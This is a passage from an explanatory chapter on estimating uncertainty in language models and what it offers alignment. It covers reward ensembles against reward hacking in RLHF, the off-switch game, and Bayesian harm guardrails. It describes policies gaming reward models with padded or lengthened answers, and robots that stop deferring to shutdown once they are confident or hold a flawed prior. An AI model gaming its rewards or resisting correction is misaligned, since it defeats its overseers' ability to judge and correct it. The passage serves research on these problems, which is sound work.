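The final softmax has no exact formula when the scores are uncertain, so Jing and colleagues replace it with a straight-line approximation around the mean scores. In the earlier Laplace example, a 2-point lead for "yes" with a standard deviation of 2 averaged out to about 78%. The straight-line version gives 88%, the same as a point estimate, plus a separate standard deviation of 21 points, which puts one standard deviation above the mean at an impossible 109%. The approximation holds only when the variance is small, which excludes the cases where uncertainty matters most.

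They tested the method on a two-layer model of width 16 that balances a pendulum on a moving cart. After training on one pendulum, the model had 400 examples to adapt to another that was ten times as heavy and ten times as long. The Bayesian version kept only one example in memory at a time, yet it balanced the pendulum more often than ordinary retraining that kept up to 50. It also took much less time per example, but each retraining run went through its stored examples 100 times. The predicted variance rose with the noise in the data and matched it better at high noise levels than at low ones.

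Scaling up is hard for the same reason as with the Laplace approximation. A full covariance matrix for one layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would have about 281 trillion entries, and dropping the entries that link different weights can make the variance far too small. Jing and colleagues already drop such links when they pass corrections back through the nonlinear steps, which have no exact formula.

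### Small models that imitate disagreement

Small draft models are another source of disagreement. Many providers already run one for speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having the draft model propose several tokens that the large model checks in a single pass. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses several draft models to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty.

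The disagreement score from the coin and town example equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, between each setting's prediction and the average prediction. Computing it directly requires many versions of the large model. Park and colleagues replace those versions with K drafts, q₁ to q_K, and keep an estimate of the large model's average prediction, p_T:

average of KL(q_k ‖ p_T) = average of KL(q_k ‖ q_mix) + KL(q_mix ‖ p_T)

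q_mix is the average of the drafts. The first term on the right measures how much the drafts disagree, and the second measures how far their average is from the large model. If two drafts give "yes" probabilities of 90% and 20% for the town's mint, their average is 55%, compared with a true average of 50%. The first term is 0.397 bits and the second is 0.007, for a total of 0.40. The true disagreement was 0.71 bits, so these drafts would detect the uncertainty but understate it.

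Park and colleagues estimate p_T by training one network to match a teacher whose weights receive fresh random noise at every step. Because the teacher keeps changing, the network does best by learning the teacher's average prediction. They train the draft models on separate portions of the large model's answers, because draft models that differ only in their random starting points make predictions that are too similar.

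With Llama-3.1-8B as the large model and 3-billion-parameter draft models, this training reduced the error of the uncertainty estimates from 0.327 to 0.204. The reference values came from three copies of the large model with random noise added to their weights. Since the researchers chose the noise instead of fitting it to data, the test measures how well the draft models imitate these noisy copies, which may not represent the large model's actual posterior.

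They then used the estimates to detect wrong answers to school maths problems:

| Method | AUROC | Computation, in passes of the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Three noisy passes of the 8B model | 0.782 | 3 |
| Six 3B drafts without the special training | 0.785 | 3.25 |
| Six 3B drafts with it | 0.784 | 3.25 |
| Six 1B drafts with it | 0.778 | 1.75 |

The special training brought the estimates closer to the simulated posterior and lowered the expected calibration error from 0.076 to 0.058, but it did not help find errors. The figures in the last column include one pass of the large model. Park and colleagues report that the 3B drafts take 0.75 times as much computation as the three-pass method, a figure that apparently excludes that pass.

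They describe the overhead as negligible because the draft models are already in memory. That would be true for a provider that already runs six of them, but ordinary speculative decoding uses one. Six 1B draft models add 75% to the computation of a single pass through the large model.

All the tests used maths problems like those the drafts had trained on. If a compute-intensive ensemble supplies examples of both, a draft or a probe can learn in training that disagreement is zero for coin questions and high for questions about obscure towns. But drafts trained only on maths haven't learned how much to disagree about a town. If the drafts and the estimate of p_T all give "yes" a probability of 95%, the formula returns zero instead of 0.71 bits.

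### Learning to infer from simulated problems

Distillation trains a network to imitate uncertainty that someone has already computed. In amortised inference, a network learns without precomputed uncertainty. It trains on a very large number of small inference problems, each with its own data, and learns to go directly from the data to the answer. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, explain that one long training phase replaces a separate calculation for every dataset. They compare this to BLOOM, a large language model that took more than a million GPU-hours and 433 megawatt-hours of electricity to train but could then write text on a single GPU.

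Imagine a program that repeatedly invents a coin, choosing its probability of heads at random between 0 and 1, and flips it a few times. A network receives the flips and has to predict the next one. It never receives the coin's true probability. If it has given heads a probability q, its loss is −log q when heads comes up and −log(1 − q) when tails does. Over many coins that happen to produce the same flips, the best q is the share of cases in which heads comes next. Under this random choice of coins, that share is

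(number of heads + 1) / (number of flips + 2)

which is what Bayes' rule gives. After three heads in four flips, the answer is 4/6, or 67%. The network learns this from examples alone, and a new coin takes one pass with no sampling over weights.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove more generally that with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the answer, the prediction with the lowest average loss is the posterior prediction. This prediction averages over every hypothesis that could have produced the data. The random process that generates the training problems acts as the prior.

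A transformer trained in this way is called a prior-fitted network. The best known is TabPFN, which takes a whole table of labelled rows as input, together with the rows to predict, and doesn't change its weights for a new table. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues presented the second version in *Nature* in January 2025, after training it on about 130 million artificial datasets. Within 2.8 seconds it outperformed a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. That version was meant for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The software normally averages several passes over reordered versions of the table, so it isn't strictly a single-pass method.

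Shreshtth and colleagues warn that amortised inference becomes less accurate and less stable when real data come from a process unlike the simulator. In the coin example, suppose every simulated coin had a probability of heads between 40% and 60%. Under that prior, the correct estimate of the probability of heads never exceeds 60%, so even a perfectly trained network would give no more than 60% after a thousand heads in a row.

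### Tests against known posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether real transformers come close to the theoretical optimum. They built tasks with an exact posterior and too many possible cases for a network to memorise.

In one task, a hidden code pairs each of 20 symbols with another symbol, and no two symbols share a partner, which allows about 2.4 quintillion possible codes. After the network has received 16 pairs, four partners remain, so the correct prediction for a new symbol gives each a 25% probability, an entropy of 2 bits. A transformer with 2.67 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits, compared with 1.85 bits for a network of the same size without attention.

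Another task used a process that moves at random among five hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. The network received the rules of the process and had to update its uncertainty after each symbol. Its average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps, 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.0288 bits at 50. When the researchers removed attention from the top two layers, the network still worked at the training length, but its error at 50 steps was 1.79 bits.

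Such high precision may not be typical. In a comparison of network designs, another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, about 650 times the first transformer's error. Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a running summary of the text, had an error of 0.024 bits in the same comparison. In a task with continuous quantities, the transformer's predictions were also further from the exact answer than in the other tasks, though much closer than those of a network without attention.

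The uncertainty Agarwal and colleagues describe is about the hidden code or state that produced the current input. They stress that they do not claim a posterior over the network's weights, which remain fixed. This uncertainty is closer to the uncertain goals of contemplative AI than to Bayesian deep learning, since a user's aim is also a hidden cause of what the user writes. But a transformer trained on symbol codes has no distribution over whether its own training taught it something false.

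### When the prior is unknown

Users of amortised inference rarely know the true prior. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh et al., 2026) studies a case in which it can be learned from the data. Suppose 512 factories each report a number of accidents, and each has an unknown underlying accident rate. A factory with no accidents this year probably has a rate above zero, but the best estimate depends on how rates vary among factories. Learning this prior from all the factories' data is called empirical Bayes.

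Cannella and colleagues train a transformer on simulated collections of factories. For each collection, the simulator creates a prior by choosing a few possible rates at random and giving them random weights, then draws each factory's rate from that prior. The transformer estimates the rates from all the counts. The researchers prove that the ideal estimator under this scheme does nearly as well as any method can, whatever the true prior, as long as no rate exceeds a fixed limit. With enough factories, the counts show which priors are plausible, so the exact choice of simulated priors matters little.

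In the experiments, the limit was 50 and the training length was 512. At that length, the transformer beat a strong classical estimator on two families of priors that differed from its training scheme. The classical method solves a new optimisation problem for every dataset, while the transformer needs one pass.

The proof concerns the ideal estimator and assumes that a transformer can approximate it. It requires a number of simulated collections that grows faster than any power of the number of factories. The ideal estimator never gives a rate above 50, even for a factory whose true rate is 80. Since training penalises squared error, the network outputs the average of the posterior, which doesn't show how wide the posterior is. One would have to train the network to predict the width as well.

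Longer inputs cause a further problem. This transformer has no position markers, and its attention takes weighted averages, so its output depends only on the proportions of the different counts. Repeating every count four times would leave the estimates unchanged, although four times as much real data should narrow the posterior. The theory predicts that for N inputs after training on n, the ideal estimator computes

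posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(n/N)

A model trained on 512 factories gives each count a quarter of its proper weight when there are 2,048 counts. Cannella and colleagues found much the same behavior in their transformers, whose error kept falling beyond the training length but could level off on long inputs.

### Do language models update in this way?

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Some researchers argue that this is approximate Bayesian inference, because training minimises the model's loss on the next token and each document has hidden causes, such as its topic and its author's purpose.

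This claim has a testable consequence. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian forecaster cannot expect its prediction to move in a particular direction. After three heads in four flips, the rule above gives heads 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7, and

(2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 2/3

so the expected new prediction equals the present one. This is the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested it in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by having language models continue sequences of data. They found violations, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it would under Bayes' rule. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

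Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but the exact results of Agarwal and colleagues don't overturn this conclusion. Those results came from networks about 3,000 times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter model, each trained on one kind of puzzle with millions of fresh examples. A language model sees most kinds of problem far less often than that, and, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, ordinary text has no known posterior to compare its predictions with. The martingale test can show that a model departs from Bayes' rule, but passing it would not show that the model had a sensible prior.

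A one-pass method saves a provider money only if its training stays relevant for long enough. Suppose the provider labels a million questions with ten-sample disagreement scores, which takes ten million passes, and trains a probe to predict the scores. Each later query then needs one pass instead of ten, so the provider recovers the passes spent on labelling after about 1.1 million queries, which a popular service could receive within a day. If users then turn to a new kind of question, each query still needs only one pass, but nobody has measured disagreement on questions of that kind. The provider would have to run the ten samples again on some of them to check whether the probe still predicts disagreement.

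## What does alignment gain for the extra computation?

Better calibration and warnings about doubtful answers are useful in any product. Advocates of uncertainty in alignment also hope for models that don't exploit mistakes in their training signal, that accept correction, and that avoid actions that might do serious harm. Experiments have mainly tested the first of these hopes, and the other two rest mostly on theory.

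### How training exploits a learned reward

Developers commonly shape a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. If two answers score r and r′, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

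1 / (1 + exp(r′ − r))

so a lead of 2 points means 88%. Further training then adjusts the language model, here called the policy, to maximise

average reward − β · KL( policy ‖ starting model )

The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from its starting point, and β sets how strongly.

An ordinary reward model is a point estimate fitted to a limited number of comparisons. As the policy trains, it produces new kinds of answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives some of them high scores. Training reinforces those answers along with the good ones. The score then keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

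An ensemble of reward models can expose some of these mistakes, because its members may disagree about an unusual answer. Instead of one model's score, training uses

mean − λ × standard deviation

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose five reward models give a plain, useful answer the scores 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2. They give a long answer full of bold type and buzzwords the scores 5, 5, 4, 1 and 0.

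| Rule | Plain answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Mean − 1 × standard deviation | 1.87 | 0.90 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score | 1.80 | 0.00 |

Averaging alone still favours the padded answer. The penalty on the standard deviation reverses the order once λ exceeds about 0.5.

### Early tests and shared mistakes

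Two groups tested such ensembles on language models in 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models to imitate it. The five models in an ensemble differed only in their random seed. In some tests, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters often disagree that much.

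In the first experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer was kept. Penalising the variance in scores or taking the lowest score prevented overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small drift penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty twenty times larger, which also removed much of the improvement.

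Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came to a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They built one kind of ensemble from reward models that shared their pretraining and another from models pretrained separately with different random seeds. On a summarisation task, the system wrote several summaries, and the reward model or ensemble picked one. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original policy:

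| What picked the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five that shared their pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Both ensembles in the table used the plain mean. Subtracting the standard deviation from it made little difference overall, and the plain mean usually performed best or nearly best. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging out individual errors, which doesn't require measuring disagreement.

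Some errors survived even in ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, it wrote roughly half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length under one reward. Under another, which scored factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these habits. If five models all give a padded answer a 5, the standard deviation is zero, and no value of λ lowers the score.

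Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where reinforcement learning pushes the policy. They warn that dropout and epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way.

### What a reward ensemble adds to training

A reward model normally runs only during training, so using an ensemble of them doesn't slow down the deployed model. To estimate the extra work, suppose the policy, its starting model and each reward model have 8 billion weights. One forward pass over an answer counts as one unit of arithmetic. Generating the answer, scoring it and computing the drift penalty take one unit each. Updating the policy takes about three, because the backward pass needs roughly twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. The total is about six units per answer with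 a single reward model.

| Reward model | Weights stored | Scoring passes | Total arithmetic per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 GB | 1 | 6 units |
| Five full copies | 80 GB | 5 | 10 units |
| Five adapters on one base model | slightly over 16 GB | 5 | 10 units |
| Five small heads on one base model | slightly over 16 GB | 1 | slightly over 6 units |

Running five full reward models adds about two-thirds to the computation in this stage. Training them adds more, and pretraining each one separately adds far more. Adapters save memory, but each still needs its own pass through the model, as in the earlier chapters on Bayesian adapters.

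An ensemble can avoid the extra passes if its members share one network and differ only in a final linear layer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes such an ensemble and uses the lowest of its members' scores as the reward. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty from an already trained reward model, to avoid the memory and computation that both full and adapter ensembles need.

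Using linear heads on a shared network saves computation but may weaken protection against reward hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapter ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear heads did. The heads all receive the same features, so if the network represents a padded answer like a good one, every head is likely to overrate it.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared small heads, adapters, dropout and a Bayesian last layer, training each on three sets of preference comparisons. The Bayesian last layer performed best in most settings, even though it runs the large network only once. It did worse than the small heads on one of the three training sets. Both methods improved considerably when they started from a network already trained as a reward model. The researchers tested adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation these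 methods required. They did not train any policies, so the comparison doesn't show which method best prevents reward hacking.

### Caution comes from the rule

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the variance penalty and the lowest score from one formula:

adjusted reward = −β log( average of exp(−r/β) )

The average runs over the possible rewards for an answer. In the simplest version, β is the same number that sets the drift penalty. When β is very large the formula gives the mean, and when β approaches zero it gives the lowest score. If the rewards follow a bell curve, it equals

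mean − variance / (2β)

which would spare developers from tuning λ separately.

For the padded answer, the exact formula and the bell-curve version both give 2.78 at β = 10. At β = 0.5, the exact value is 0.74, but the bell-curve version gives −1.4, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% with five members, and by the same formula, reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. A Bayesian last layer avoids this sampling error because it calculates the variance directly, though the variance can still be wrong.

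Their derivation also has an optimistic version. If a designer treats exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that an answer is good and averages over the uncertain reward, the resulting score adds the variance instead of subtracting it. At β = 1, a bell curve with the padded answer's mean and variance gives 5.2, compared with 0.8 under the cautious rule. A distribution over rewards therefore makes a system careful only if the designer also chooses a rule that guards against the bad cases.

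### Recent substitutes for an ensemble

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The researchers adjust the ranges on separate labelled examples so that about 90% contain the true score, and treat a wide range as a sign that the score is unreliable.

They apply this to GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average. In their illustration, a concise answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the average of four answers is 9. Ordinary GRPO divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation, which gives the concise answer −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. Training then discourages the concise answer, even though it is better, and encourages the padded one.

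Their correction subtracts the average noise variance from the observed variance to estimate how much the answers really differ. It measures the scores on that new scale and multiplies each by

real variance / (real variance + noise variance of that answer)

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for each of the others. The average noise variance is then 28, so 16 of the observed variance of 44 is real. The padded answer's value falls from 1.66 to 0.38. But the group average is still 9, so the concise answer's value is still negative, at −0.20, and training still discourages it.

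The method predicted scores somewhat better than the alternatives on the half of the answers with the narrowest ranges. On one dataset, it explained 54% of the variance in the scores, compared with 53% for the best alternative and 40% for an ensemble. Pan and colleagues also claim less reward hacking in the abstract, but their experiments test only the reward model, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work. They acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable when the policy's answers differ greatly from the calibration examples.

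Training results exist for other kinds of agent. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement among human annotators and reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. The tests covered simple decision problems and simulated robots, where running several networks takes little computation. They don't show whether an ensemble would detect a flattering paragraph that every member scores highly.

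### Why an uncertain machine might accept correction

A distribution over human preferences could also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

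If the person knows U and chooses correctly, the options are worth

acting = average of U
waiting = average of max(U, 0)

Waiting is never worse, because the person allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. Suppose the action is worth 10 if the person wants it and −20 if not:

| Robot's probability that the person wants it | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
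|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.35 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.40 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.50 |

The robot gains a lot by waiting for its supervisor when it is 70% confident, but nothing when it is 100% confident, even if the supervisor is perfect. If the supervisor errs 5% of the time, the robot does better by acting alone once its confidence exceeds 97.4%. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five summary statistics.

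### When the incentive fades

A robot that learns from people becomes more confident about what they want, so it has less reason to wait. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Within the game, a robot that has learned people's preferences correctly no longer needs correction, and defenders of the approach can give this as a reply. But people outside the game can't easily tell such a robot from one that is confidently wrong.

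The second case can arise from a bad prior. Suppose the robot initially puts the probability that the action is harmful at 1 in 1,000, and someone whose choices are wrong 5% of the time tries to stop it. The robot's probability of harm rises to 1.9%, and it still expects a value of 9.4 from going ahead. The robot would need to see three independent attempts to stop it before it expected acting to be worse than switching off. If the prior probability of harm is exactly zero, no number of attempts is enough. Ryan Carey made a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), with examples in which an error in the robot's model of possible rewards removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

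The person must also know something that the machine doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who each observe only part of the situation. A machine that observes everything the person observes has no incentive to defer. According to the paper, simple fixes such as giving the person more information or the machine less can make the machine defer less. As AI systems learn more than their supervisors about a task, the incentive to defer protects people less.

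One could deliberately preserve some doubt. Laukkonen and colleagues propose an exponent on the prior, which kept the less likely goal at about 6% in the earlier example, however much evidence arrived. In the off-switch example, a robot with 6% doubt would keep waiting because its confidence would never reach 97.4%. But it would also gradually forget what people had told it. The GPT-4o prompt test by Laukkonen and colleagues doesn't address this trade-off, since it measured answer quality, not whether the model accepted correction.

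Other designs don't rely on uncertainty alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a wider game in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences that a person communicates. The machine should not block or cause its own shutdown, and should otherwise work normally. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. Non-Archimedean utilities can place one aim above any amount of another, so that no amount of completed work could justify blocking shutdown. These changes to the objective don't in themselves require many passes through a network.

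### Blocking actions that might do harm

Deference works only if a person can judge the action in time. A guardrail checks each proposed action automatically. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that evaluates each action under many hypotheses about how the world works and blocks it if a plausible hypothesis predicts too high a risk of harm.

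Suppose three hypotheses fit the evidence to different degrees:

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 30% | 0.0270 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.0090 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, 3.7%, so a system with a limit of 5% would allow the action. The cautious rule picks the hypothesis with the largest product, B, and blocks the action because B's 30% estimate of harm is above the limit. A hypothesis has to be both dangerous and reasonably well supported to be chosen, so the rule doesn't block an action over every far-fetched danger.

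Bengio and colleagues prove bounds on the true risk, but under strong assumptions. The true hypothesis must be among those considered and have a prior above zero. The guardrail needs accurate posterior probabilities and a definition of harm that it can evaluate. When data are drawn independently from one fixed source, the bound applies after enough observations. A second version drops the independence assumption and uses a set of plausible hypotheses that contains the true one with high probability. If that set is too broad, the guardrail will block many harmless actions.

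A few samples from the posterior are a poor way to apply this rule. Ten independent draws would miss hypothesis C about 90% of the time, and it takes 299 draws to have a 95% chance of including it. Omitting a rare hypothesis barely changes an average, but a worst-case check needs to search for dangerous hypotheses. That search would be much harder across the possible weights of a large network than across the three rows of a table.

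They ran their experiments in a small simulated game of repeated choices, and they list the steps towards a practical guardrail as open problems. The simpler safety classifiers that AI companies already deploy estimate whether a prompt or an answer violates a policy, usually without computing a posterior over different accounts of the world.

### Uncertain weights and uncertain goals

All three arguments depend on uncertainty about the reward, the person's preferences or the consequences of an action. A distribution over a language model's weights captures this uncertainty only indirectly. Ten samples from it are ten slightly different text predictors. Their next-word predictions may differ without reflecting any uncertainty about what the user wants, and they may all pursue the same mistaken aim.

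Weight uncertainty in a reward model comes closest to the kind of uncertainty that the arguments depend on, because each draw of the weights assigns its own value to an action. Suppose five draws value an action at 5, 4, 2, −1 and −5, compared with doing nothing. Acting has an average value of 1. A person who knows which draw is right would allow the action only when its value is positive, so waiting for that person has an average value of (5 + 4 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 2.2, and asking is worthwhile. A system can use the same five values to compute a penalty during training and to decide whether to ask for permission afterwards.

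However, a policy trained with a cautious reward is still a point estimate and doesn't contain this distribution. To defer because of reward uncertainty, a deployed system would have to keep the ensemble and run it before important actions. At least one of the sampled reward models must also represent the correct preferences. If all five were trained on the same misleading comparisons, they may all score the action favorably, and the calculated value of asking is then zero.

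If the list of possible goals is short, the system could keep a probability for each goal without estimating uncertainty over its weights. This would take very little computation. But if the right goal isn't on the list, sampling more sets of weights won't add it.

### Who would pay?

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. A company can absorb a small tax, but a large one gives its customers a reason to buy from a competitor that skips the safety measure.

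A reward ensemble makes training more expensive. If the reinforcement learning stage costs $1 million, the five full reward models in the example add about $670,000, not counting the cost of training the ensemble. Spread over 10 billion queries, that is less than a hundredth of a cent per query. A guardrail or an ensemble that runs during use adds to the cost of every action it checks.

Companies already accept some overhead of this second kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests added 23.7% to the computation for each query. In January 2026, Anthropic put the figure for a redesigned version at about 1%. Companies also accept far larger increases when a model reasons before answering. *LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that reasoning models produced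 about eight times as many tokens as other models.

| Addition | Approximate use, compared with one plain answer |
|---|---|
| Redesigned safety classifiers | 1.01 times the computation |
| Earlier safety classifiers | 1.24 times the computation |
| Ten more samples for 5% of queries | 1.5 times the computation |
| Reasoning before the answer | 8 times the tokens |
| Ten samples for every query | up to 10 times the computation |

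Sampling every query ten times thus takes computation in the same range as reasoning. However, customers pay for reasoning because it gives them better answers. They may also pay for uncertainty that catches mistakes in their own work, but they have less reason to pay for a lower risk of harm to other people. The two overheads also multiply, so ten samples from a model that reasons at length can take nearly 80 times as many tokens as one answer without reasoning.

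Falling prices would make even a tenfold increase in computation affordable fairly soon. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, November 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At those rates, falling prices would offset a tenfold overhead in 1 to 1.4 years, and the 1.5-fold overhead of selective sampling in two to three months.

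Falling computing prices help competitors too. If an ordinary query costs 1 cent and a safer version costs 10 cents, a tenfold fall in prices over a year brings them to 0.1 cents and 1 cent. The safer version then costs what the ordinary version did a year earlier, but it is still ten times as expensive. A company could spend the same money on a larger model or longer reasoning, which customers would notice sooner. A rule that applied to all competitors would remove this disadvantage, though customers would still pay more.
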